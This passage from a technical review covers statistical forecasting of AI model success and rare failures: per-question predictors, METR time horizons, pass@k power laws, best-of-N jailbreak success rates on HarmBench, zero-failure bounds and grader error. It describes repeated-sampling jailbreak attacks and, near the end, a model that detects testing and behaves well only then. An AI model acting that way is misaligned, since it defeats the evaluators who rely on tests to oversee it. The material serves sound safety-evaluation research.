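On familiar questions, the demand ratings separated successes from failures slightly better than the word embeddings and no better than the fine-tuned model, but they held up better than both on new questions. An AUC of 0.75 still means that when a success is paired with a failure, the failure gets the higher forecast about a quarter of the time. On new benchmarks, the forecasts for OpenAI's o1 were better calibrated than those for GPT-4o, with an error of 1.5 points against 5.8, but worse at picking out failures, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.83.

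Zhou and colleagues think the drop on new benchmarks comes mainly from gaps in the training data, which lacks many combinations of demands and has few questions hard enough for the strongest models. They expect broader data to fix this, but they have not shown that it does. They also attribute an important share of the forecasts' success to the form of the questions. The ratings cover how unusual a question is, which affects whether a model could have memorised it, and how much work it involves. Zhou and colleagues credit these two features, along with how easily a question can be guessed.

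Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the later version published in *Nature*, describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the original questions correctly and o1 answered 84%, so always predicting success, without distinguishing between questions, would have given those same baseline accuracies.

In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast these forecasts with general factors, which explain a model's average benchmark scores but not its answers to particular questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the ratings to choose small subsets of a benchmark for testing.

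### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, rates difficulty with a single number: how long a task takes a human expert. It uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Unlike an ordinary difficulty estimate, it is available before any AI system has tried the task.

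For example, with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, the agent has a 60% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a 20-hour task. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. In the example, a threefold error would change a 50% forecast to 34% or 66%.

Results on individual tasks scatter widely around the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% is roughly right on average for these tasks, but the time people needed did not predict which tasks GPT-5 would always pass and which it would always fail.

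Agents also sometimes fail very short tasks, which the formula treats as almost certain successes. These failures flatten the fitted curve and can distort the horizon. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better results. METR also compared how well several curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with one shared slope for all AI models did best, which suggests there are too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

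Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere, so human time does little to predict which tasks within that range an agent will fail. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

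A horizon is a kind of average. *How to game the METR plot* describes an attempt to derive horizons from overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without using results on individual tasks. This is plausible because, if the slope in the formula is fixed, the best-fitting h depends on the results only through the weighted average success rate.

METR's latest measurements appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The previous set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The new set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that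 take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who knows only how long a task takes a person would miss this difference.

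### Success on one task may say little about the next

Knowing the subject area may not help much either. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave language models rows from 31 datasets, on subjects such as medicine and finance, and asked them to predict one column from the others. Varying the column to be predicted produced 316 tasks, each scored by the AUC of the language model's own predictions.

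GPT-4o-mini's median AUC was 0.72, but many datasets included some tasks below 0.5 and others above 0.9. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in its scores, so knowing a dataset's average would reduce the standard deviation of the error in predicting a task's score by only about 10%. A hospital that found a model good at predicting one patient characteristic would therefore have little reason to trust it on another.

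Some columns are hard to predict by any method. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional model trained on the correct answers, and the share of variance that lay between datasets rose to 53%. This suggests that language models are better at some subjects than others, but users usually care about the unadjusted score.

The probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with a median error of 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini. On many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. Predictions close to 0 or 1 still tended to be more accurate, so on tasks a model handled well, its probabilities could help decide which cases to send to a person. Asking the models to rate their own skill at a task was less reliable than looking at the distribution of their predictions, which can be done without knowing the correct answers.

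### Publishing per-question results

All of these methods depend on results for individual questions or tasks, which developers and researchers rarely publish. Schellaert and colleagues name BIG-Bench and HELM, another large collection of language-model tests, as exceptions. Some results also can't be collected later because developers withdraw the models. Pacchiardi and colleagues released the answers of 14 OpenAI models to 37,529 reasoning questions, collected before OpenAI withdrew the older models in January 2024.

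Individual results can also help explain a surprising average. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Task-level results showed that almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model had improved greatly over its predecessor. The drop might have suggested that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since the model also does well on similar problems elsewhere.

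Evaluators can publish results without the questions. This addresses the main argument against publication, which is that developers could train on the questions and make later scores misleading. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private while releasing its data. A table of right and wrong answers is enough for item response theory, and adding demand ratings would also allow forecasts for new questions. Only assessors that predict success from the question text would need the questions.

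## Why does success over repeated attempts follow a power law only in the average?

A model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. This is usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a single question, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many questions, it often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because questions differ in difficulty and after many attempts almost all the remaining failures are on the hardest ones. A small test measures success rates on those questions poorly, which limits any forecast for large k.

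### The puzzle

Two studies from 2024 found the power law. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave language models 10,000 attempts at each of several mathematics and programming problems. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 times per prompt to get harmful answers from models trained to refuse. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When the failure rate x is small, −ln(1 − x) is close to x, so the failure rate follows nearly the same law.

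Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is odd here. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Each further attempt multiplies this probability by 1 − p, so it should fall exponentially. The researchers checked the individual problems and prompts in both studies and found an exponential fall on each one.

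A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose the values of p in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is 1% at k = 99. A question with p = 0.1 is harder than 90% of this benchmark, yet its own failure rate at k = 99 is only about 0.003%. The average is so much higher because of even harder questions. Those with p below 0.03 make up 3% of the benchmark and account for about 95% of the remaining failures. If the benchmark had no questions with p below 0.01, the average failure rate after 999 attempts would be about 4 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1,000.

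### From the hardest questions to the exponent

The same reasoning works for other distributions. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the benchmark. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. Suppose that f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) there. Substituting z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

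average failure rate ≈ C·k^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1)·e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k. The questions still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k, and their share of the benchmark is proportional to (1/k)^b. In the uniform case, b = 1, which gives the 1/k found above.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a density of this shape near zero is enough to produce a power law with exponent b. They also proved the converse, that if the average follows a power law at large k, the density must have this shape. The converse assumes that the density is well behaved near zero and that no share of the questions has p = 0.

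On a real benchmark, the power law can hold only over a limited range of k. The theorems describe what happens as k grows without limit, but a real benchmark has a finite number of problems. An average over 128 problems is a sum of 128 exponentials. As k grows, the hardest solvable problem eventually determines how the sum changes, so the average falls exponentially too, or levels off if some problems are impossible.

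### Where the pattern held and where it broke

The mathematics data came from testing seven Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The fitted exponent b rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. According to the fitted curves, the largest model's success rate rises from 1.6% with one attempt to 87% with 10,000, and the smallest model's from 0.03% to 26%. The smallest model would therefore still fail about three quarters of the problems after 10,000 attempts. This is far from the large-k range that the theorems cover, so its exponent may not describe the hardest problems well.

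The harmful-request data covered 159 prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The exponents for six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were between 0.26 and 0.49. These estimates are rougher because Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a prompt after its first success, and the timing of one success is weak evidence about p.

A seventh model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law. Its average failure rate fell faster because all 159 prompts succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no tail of highly resistant prompts to slow the decline. Such prompts are at the opposite end of the distribution from the riskiest queries, which largely determine when a deployed model first fails.

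Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why so many benchmarks have a tail of the right shape. Designers may deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to report a striking pattern such as a power law. If so, the exponent depends partly on the choice of questions, and a forecaster has little reason to expect the same exponent on a different set.

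### Fitting the distribution instead of the curve

The standard way to forecast pass@k is to plot the average against k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the distribution of p first. Their distributional estimator fits a flexible distribution to the number of successes on each problem. It treats a problem with no successes in n attempts as having p between 0 and 1/n, not as impossible. The fitted distribution then gives the average failure rate at any k.

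When they used all the real data, the distributional estimator and the straight-line fit gave similar exponents. To find out which needed less data, they generated synthetic results with a known exponent and gave both methods small samples. The distributional estimator's relative error was about ten times lower. The straight-line fit would have needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to match it. The size of this advantage on real benchmarks is less certain, because nobody knows their true exponents.

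A common choice for the distribution is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), and the uniform distribution is the case α = β = 1. Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so the exponent of the power law is α:

average failure rate ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

The table compares two benchmarks on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

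| Attempts per question | Failure rate if every question has p = 0.1 | Failure rate if p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 57% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 999 | Practically zero | 6.5% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that, for a given average success rate, any variation in difficulty between questions lowers pass@k when k is at least 2. A forecaster who knows only the average score and treats every question alike will therefore overestimate the success rate over repeated attempts.

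### Counting successes properly

A test gives the number of successes in n attempts at a question, not p itself. If p follows a beta distribution across questions, this number follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the variation between questions with chance variation in the attempts on each one. Fitting this distribution to the counts avoids treating a noisy success rate as exact.

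Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, used this to improve on its estimator in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They found that the earlier fitting method gave too much weight to very hard problems and so underestimated pass@k at large k. They also criticised the straight-line method because its data points all come from the same attempts, which makes their errors related, and because the early part of the curve may follow a different power law from the later part. For example, if the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2, a line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at k = 1,000, but the true rate is 1.3%.

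Their method also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since more data on easy problems hardly affects the forecast. They tested it on mathematics, programming and harmful-request benchmarks, comparing each forecast, made from 10,000 attempts in total, with results measured from 10,000 attempts per problem. The method's forecasts were the closest across models and datasets, while the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. On these benchmarks they could not separate the benefit of choosing problems from the benefit of better fitting. Even unlimited attempts would not guarantee a correct forecast, because the method converges on the best-fitting beta distribution and the real distribution may have another shape.

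Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the beta-binomial distribution to the 159 HarmBench prompts. They estimate α from n attempts per prompt and then extrapolate from the observed failure rate:

failure rate at N attempts ≈ (failure rate at n attempts) · (n/N)^α

Here a failure is a prompt that produced no harmful answer in any attempt. If 30% of prompts are failures after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% should still be failures after 1,000.

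They tested this in 12 settings, which differed in the model, the attack method and the automatic judge. They used 100 attempts per prompt to forecast the share of prompts that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each prompt's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts, missed by 12.04 points. The simpler method does badly because it assumes that a prompt with no observed successes will never succeed. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.002 has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

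The largest error was about 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true figure of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to understate the risk. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine settings, failed in two and was borderline in one, although the forecasts in the failed cases were fairly accurate. Feng and colleagues also found that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse with more attempts. On one model, the method with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

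All these forecasts extend the number of attempts tenfold. They cover the same prompts as the test, and Feng and colleagues warn that α may change if the prompts change.

### What n attempts can establish

Much of this accuracy depends on assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose a model attempts each of a million questions once and solves half. Every question might have p = 0.5, or half might have p = 1 and the other half p = 0. A second attempt would raise the share solved to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second. Adding more questions with one attempt each can't distinguish the two cases.

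Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, extend this to any number of attempts. Counts from n attempts per question determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across the benchmark. These averages are enough to calculate pass@k for every k up to n, but generally not for larger k, however many questions the benchmark has. For n = 64, they construct a distribution that gives exactly the same counts as the uniform one. The average failure rate follows a power law under the uniform distribution but eventually falls exponentially under the constructed one.

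To test how much this matters in practice, they used four sets of results from *Large Language Monkeys*. They calculated how precisely a test with 16 attempts per problem, and an unlimited number of similar problems, could determine the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The highest failure rate compatible with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to about 3% for the two MATH cases and almost nothing for GSM8K. The shape of the distribution therefore matters much less once a test includes a moderate number of attempts per problem, at least on these benchmarks and up to 1,000 attempts. A real test would also have sampling error because its number of problems is limited.

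GSM8K also shows how a beta distribution can fail. Llama 3 70B solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and its success rate on every other problem was above 20%. Almost all the failures at k = 1,000 therefore came from that problem. A beta distribution is too smooth to represent such an isolated case well. Singh and Singh found that, after a small correction for problems with few or no successes, a beta-binomial forecast understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

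This complicates the choice between testing more queries and making more attempts on each. With 10,000 attempts in total and typical values of α and β, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts on each of 1,000 queries gave the most precise estimate of α. That split is good if the beta distribution is right, but so few attempts per query provide little evidence about whether it is.

### Impossible or one in a million?

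The most serious difficulty is with problems that the model never solves. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Llama 3 70B solved 53 of 140 problems at least once in 10,000 attempts and never solved the other 87. A problem with a one-in-a-million chance of being solved on each attempt would go unsolved in 10,000 attempts 99% of the time, so this result can't distinguish such a problem from an impossible one.

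With a million attempts, pass@k will stay near 38% if the 87 problems are impossible. If each has p = one in a million, about 55 of them will be solved and pass@k will rise to about 77%. The data on these 87 problems are the same in every case, so any forecast between or beyond these figures comes from the assumed distribution.

Under a beta distribution, no question has p exactly 0, so predicted success always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe a version that adds a share π of questions with p = 0, which makes success level off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate because impossible questions look just like extremely resistant ones. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with 10,000 attempts per question, they can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for far larger numbers of attempts.

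Mistakes by the scorer, the program that marks the answers, have the opposite effect. Singh and Singh note that p describes the whole test, including the scorer. If a scorer wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, an impossible problem has a 63% chance of appearing solved within 1,000 attempts, and the tail of hard problems would seem to disappear. A scorer that never recognised an unusual correct answer would instead make a solvable problem look impossible.

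### When attempts are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^k assumes that p stays the same across attempts. This is reasonable when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly in separate conversations, and Bay and Yearick report almost no dependence between such attempts once they account for the problem's difficulty. But a programmer who sees an error message will usually pass it on to the model, and an attacker can change a request after a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use the results of earlier attempts.

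If p_j is the chance of success on attempt j after all the earlier ones have failed, the probability that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Suppose p starts at 0.01 and doubles after every ten failures. The chance of failing 50 times in a row is then about 4%, compared with 61% if p had stayed at 0.01. A forecast that assumes independent attempts would greatly understate a persistent user's chance of success. Such a forecast can also be too high, since a model that sees its earlier answers may repeat the same mistake.

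Even with independent attempts, pass@k can overstate how useful a model is, because it counts a question as solved if any answer is right. Someone still has to identify the right answer. A test suite can often do this for a program, but many questions have no reliable check, and the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly appear within 100 attempts, but the most common answer will probably be the wrong one. Bay and Yearick show that more attempts make this more likely.

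## What does a test without failures say about harm across a deployment?

A problem that a model never solves in 10,000 attempts may be impossible for it or only very hard. Similarly, a harmful behaviour that never appears in a test may be impossible or only rare. A test without failures does put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, but after 1,000 attempts that limit is still about 3 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader detects every failure.

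### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen output shows the behaviour. If the tests are independent, all m of them will be clean with probability (1 − p)^m. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The middle expression is the exact binomial bound. The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%, but for ten tests the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a 6% risk of it.

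The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate is above the limit, a clean result will occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit rises from 3/m to 4.6/m. If the test finds failures, the limit is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. This is about 4.7/m for one failure and 6.3/m for two.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one failure is expected in N uses, a developer needs about 3N tests without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million, for example, takes about 3 million such tests. As Jones and colleagues point out, a test can therefore miss failures just because it is smaller than the deployment, even if its queries come from the same distribution.

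Adding up such limits overstates the overall risk. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure in each of ten categories that make up equal shares of the traffic. Any one category could have a failure rate of 0.3%, but if all ten did, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests would be 0.05^10. The limit for the traffic as a whole is 0.03%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism.

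### What a prior changes

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for p, the prior, and updates it with the test results. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit after m clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/(m+1)), almost the same as before. The analysis also gives a direct forecast. The probability that the next N outputs will all be clean is

(m + 1)/(m + N + 1)

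After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of a million clean uses is therefore 0.1%. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar formula for running time. If we know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000.

A developer may have good reasons to expect a much lower rate. In the simplest case, using that expectation as a prior is like adding imaginary clean tests to the real ones. A prior equivalent to 3 million clean tests supports a limit of one in a million, but the 1,000 real tests then contribute almost nothing to it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, has to believe that conclusion before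 the test starts.

They also considered whether a good track record could justify such a belief. If n earlier projects all met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. They think even this is optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones.

The doubt that remains about a safety claim can matter more than the claim itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that such doubt is unavoidable and that expert judgement will keep playing a part in safety claims. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model's failure rate is below one in 10,000. If nothing is known about the rate when the expert is wrong, the model might then fail every time, so the failure rate averaged over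 both possibilities could be just over 1%.

Some developers may think it quite likely that their model can't produce the behaviour at all. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be zero or one in a million. A thousand tests without a failure raise the probability that the rate is zero from 50% to 50.03%, and 3 million raise it to 95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to work out which claims a safety test can support. The table compares a given failure rate with half that rate for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Each entry is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate, so an entry of 1 means the result is no evidence for either rate.

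| Higher rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A test without failures is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds of a rate below about 1 in 70,000 relative to a rate half as large.

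Kaur also emphasises that a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure when the rate is 1%. This is true, but both results in that row favour the lower rate, since 520 prompts should produce about five failures at 1%. The comparison therefore does not show that evidence for a lower rate would outweigh evidence for a higher one.

Better attacks can reduce the number of tests needed. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attack provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real attack would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

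### Aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a system fail with probability at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

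Such a requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for civil aircraft, whose critical systems must have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut that resembles a scaling law. Testers fix each bug as they find it, plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of bugs removed, and extend the line. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The extended line reached the aircraft requirement at 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, so nobody could check whether the forecast was right.

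Fixes also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. A change that removes one fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini say the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a language model after finding a failure can't simply add the tests the old model passed to those the new model passes.

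*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

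Language models are easier to test in one respect, since a developer can run many copies at once and can afford three million short queries. Three million runs of an agent (a model that works through a long task with software tools) may cost too much, and people have to check at least some of the results. At billions of queries a day, even a proven limit of one failure per million queries would allow thousands of failures daily.

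### How small risks add up

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure in a deployment. If query i produces the behaviour with probability p_i, and the outputs are independent, it equals

1 − ∏(1 − p_i) ≈ 1 − e^(−Σp_i)

where the approximation holds if every p_i is small. For a million uses at one in a million each, the sum is 1 and the aggregate risk is about 63%. It is 9.5% for 100,000 uses and 95% for 3 million.

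The expected number of failures is the sum of the p_i, whether or not the outputs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures in deployment. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In about 14% of outputs, one model, Gemma, neither refused nor produced anything the grader labelled harmful. Counting these outputs as failures would add about 141,000 to the forecast for a million similar prompts.

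The same expected number of failures can come from very different sets of queries. Suppose ten queries out of a million have an elicitation probability of 0.1 and the rest have zero. The expected number is again 1, and the aggregate risk is 65%. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen queries has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten, so forecasting such extremes requires more than a count of failures.

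The test must also contain the same mix of queries as the deployment. If it leaves out a kind of query that makes up 1% of real traffic, 1,000 tests without a failure provide no evidence about those queries. All of them might fail, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into one for another.

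### Ten samples are not ten tests

Testers often sample several outputs for each query. This is cheap, but outputs for the same query tend to succeed or fail together. If k samples from each of n queries have a correlation of ρ within each query, the standard formula for the effective sample size is

n·k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten samples from each of 1,000 queries, with ρ = 0.5, are equivalent to 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800, independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 600, instead of the 1 in 3,300 it would give for 10,000 independent trials. More samples per query would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2,000 trials. A thousand new queries with one sample each would add another thousand.

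The formula is designed for the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only approximate for a test without failures. Suppose a small share of queries are vulnerable and each of these fails half the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Ten samples of a vulnerable query will almost always include a failure, so the clean test is worth about 2,000 independent trials. If elicitation probabilities instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the test is worth about 2,900. The beta figure is higher because that distribution includes many queries that fail only occasionally, and repeated sampling helps find them.

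Results on different queries can also be correlated. A thousand prompts made by rewording 50 attacks may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials if a model that resists one wording of an attack resists them all. This correlation is hard to estimate from a test without failures, because the results don't show which outputs would have failed together.

### When the grader makes mistakes

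Large tests usually rely on another language model to grade the outputs. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and c its specificity (the share of harmless outputs it passes). The share of outputs flagged is

flagged rate = s·θ + (1 − c)·(1 − θ)

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the grader will flag 10 real failures and about 1,000 harmless outputs. The flagged rate is about a hundred times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same upward bias when the true rate is low.

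*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classic correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the equation for θ:

θ = (flagged rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

At low failure rates, this requires an extremely precise value for c. If people check 10,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the standard error of its false-alarm rate is about 0.03%, which is 32 times the failure rate the tester is trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to the size of the failure rate would require checking about 10 million harmless outputs.

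An easier solution is to have people review everything the grader flags. In this example, they would have to read about 1,010 outputs to find the 10 real failures. But this wouldn't find the failures that the grader missed.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the grader misses failures. If the grader catches a known share s of failures, and the failures are otherwise independent, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(s·m). With s = 0.2 and a thousand unflagged outputs, the limit is 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates about that sensitivity for a grader of a live transaction system, although it counts patterns of failure rather than single outputs. It concludes that a grader's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent data from people. This is consistent with the formula, because the limit grows without bound as s approaches zero, and s can be estimated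 only from checked examples.

### Failures that share a cause

A flaw may affect every copy of a model at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and that the flaw, if present, causes a failure once in 10,000 uses. The average failure rate is one in a million, the same as if every use carried an independent one-in-a-million risk. But over a million uses, the possible flaw means a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 100, whereas the independent risks would probably cause no more than two.

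| | Independent failures | One possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 50 | Practically zero | 1% |

When failures come from a shared flaw, a deployment has either no failures or about 100. Using the average rate in the aggregate risk formula would overstate the chance of at least one failure and understate the chance of about 100. If the developer shuts the model down after the first failure, a shared flaw may do less harm than independent failures at the same average rate, but it may do much more if all the failures happen before anyone notices.

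A shared flaw can be easier to find than independent failures. If it would show up in testing as often as in use, 30,000 clean tests reduce the probability that it exists from 1% to about 0.05%. Ruling out independent failures at one in a million takes a hundred times as many tests. But clean tests provide no evidence against a flaw triggered only by something found in deployment, such as a new software tool.

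Kaur raises a difficult case in which a model detects that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test. All its answers then depend on that one decision, so adding more prompts provides little further evidence. If a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model behaves well only when tested, a million tests without failures will not reduce that estimate.

Shared causes of failure also weaken layered safeguards. If two filters each miss one harmful output in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But suppose 1% of harmful outputs are hard to recognise, and each filter independently misses a tenth of those and catches everything else. Each filter still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate in the first case.

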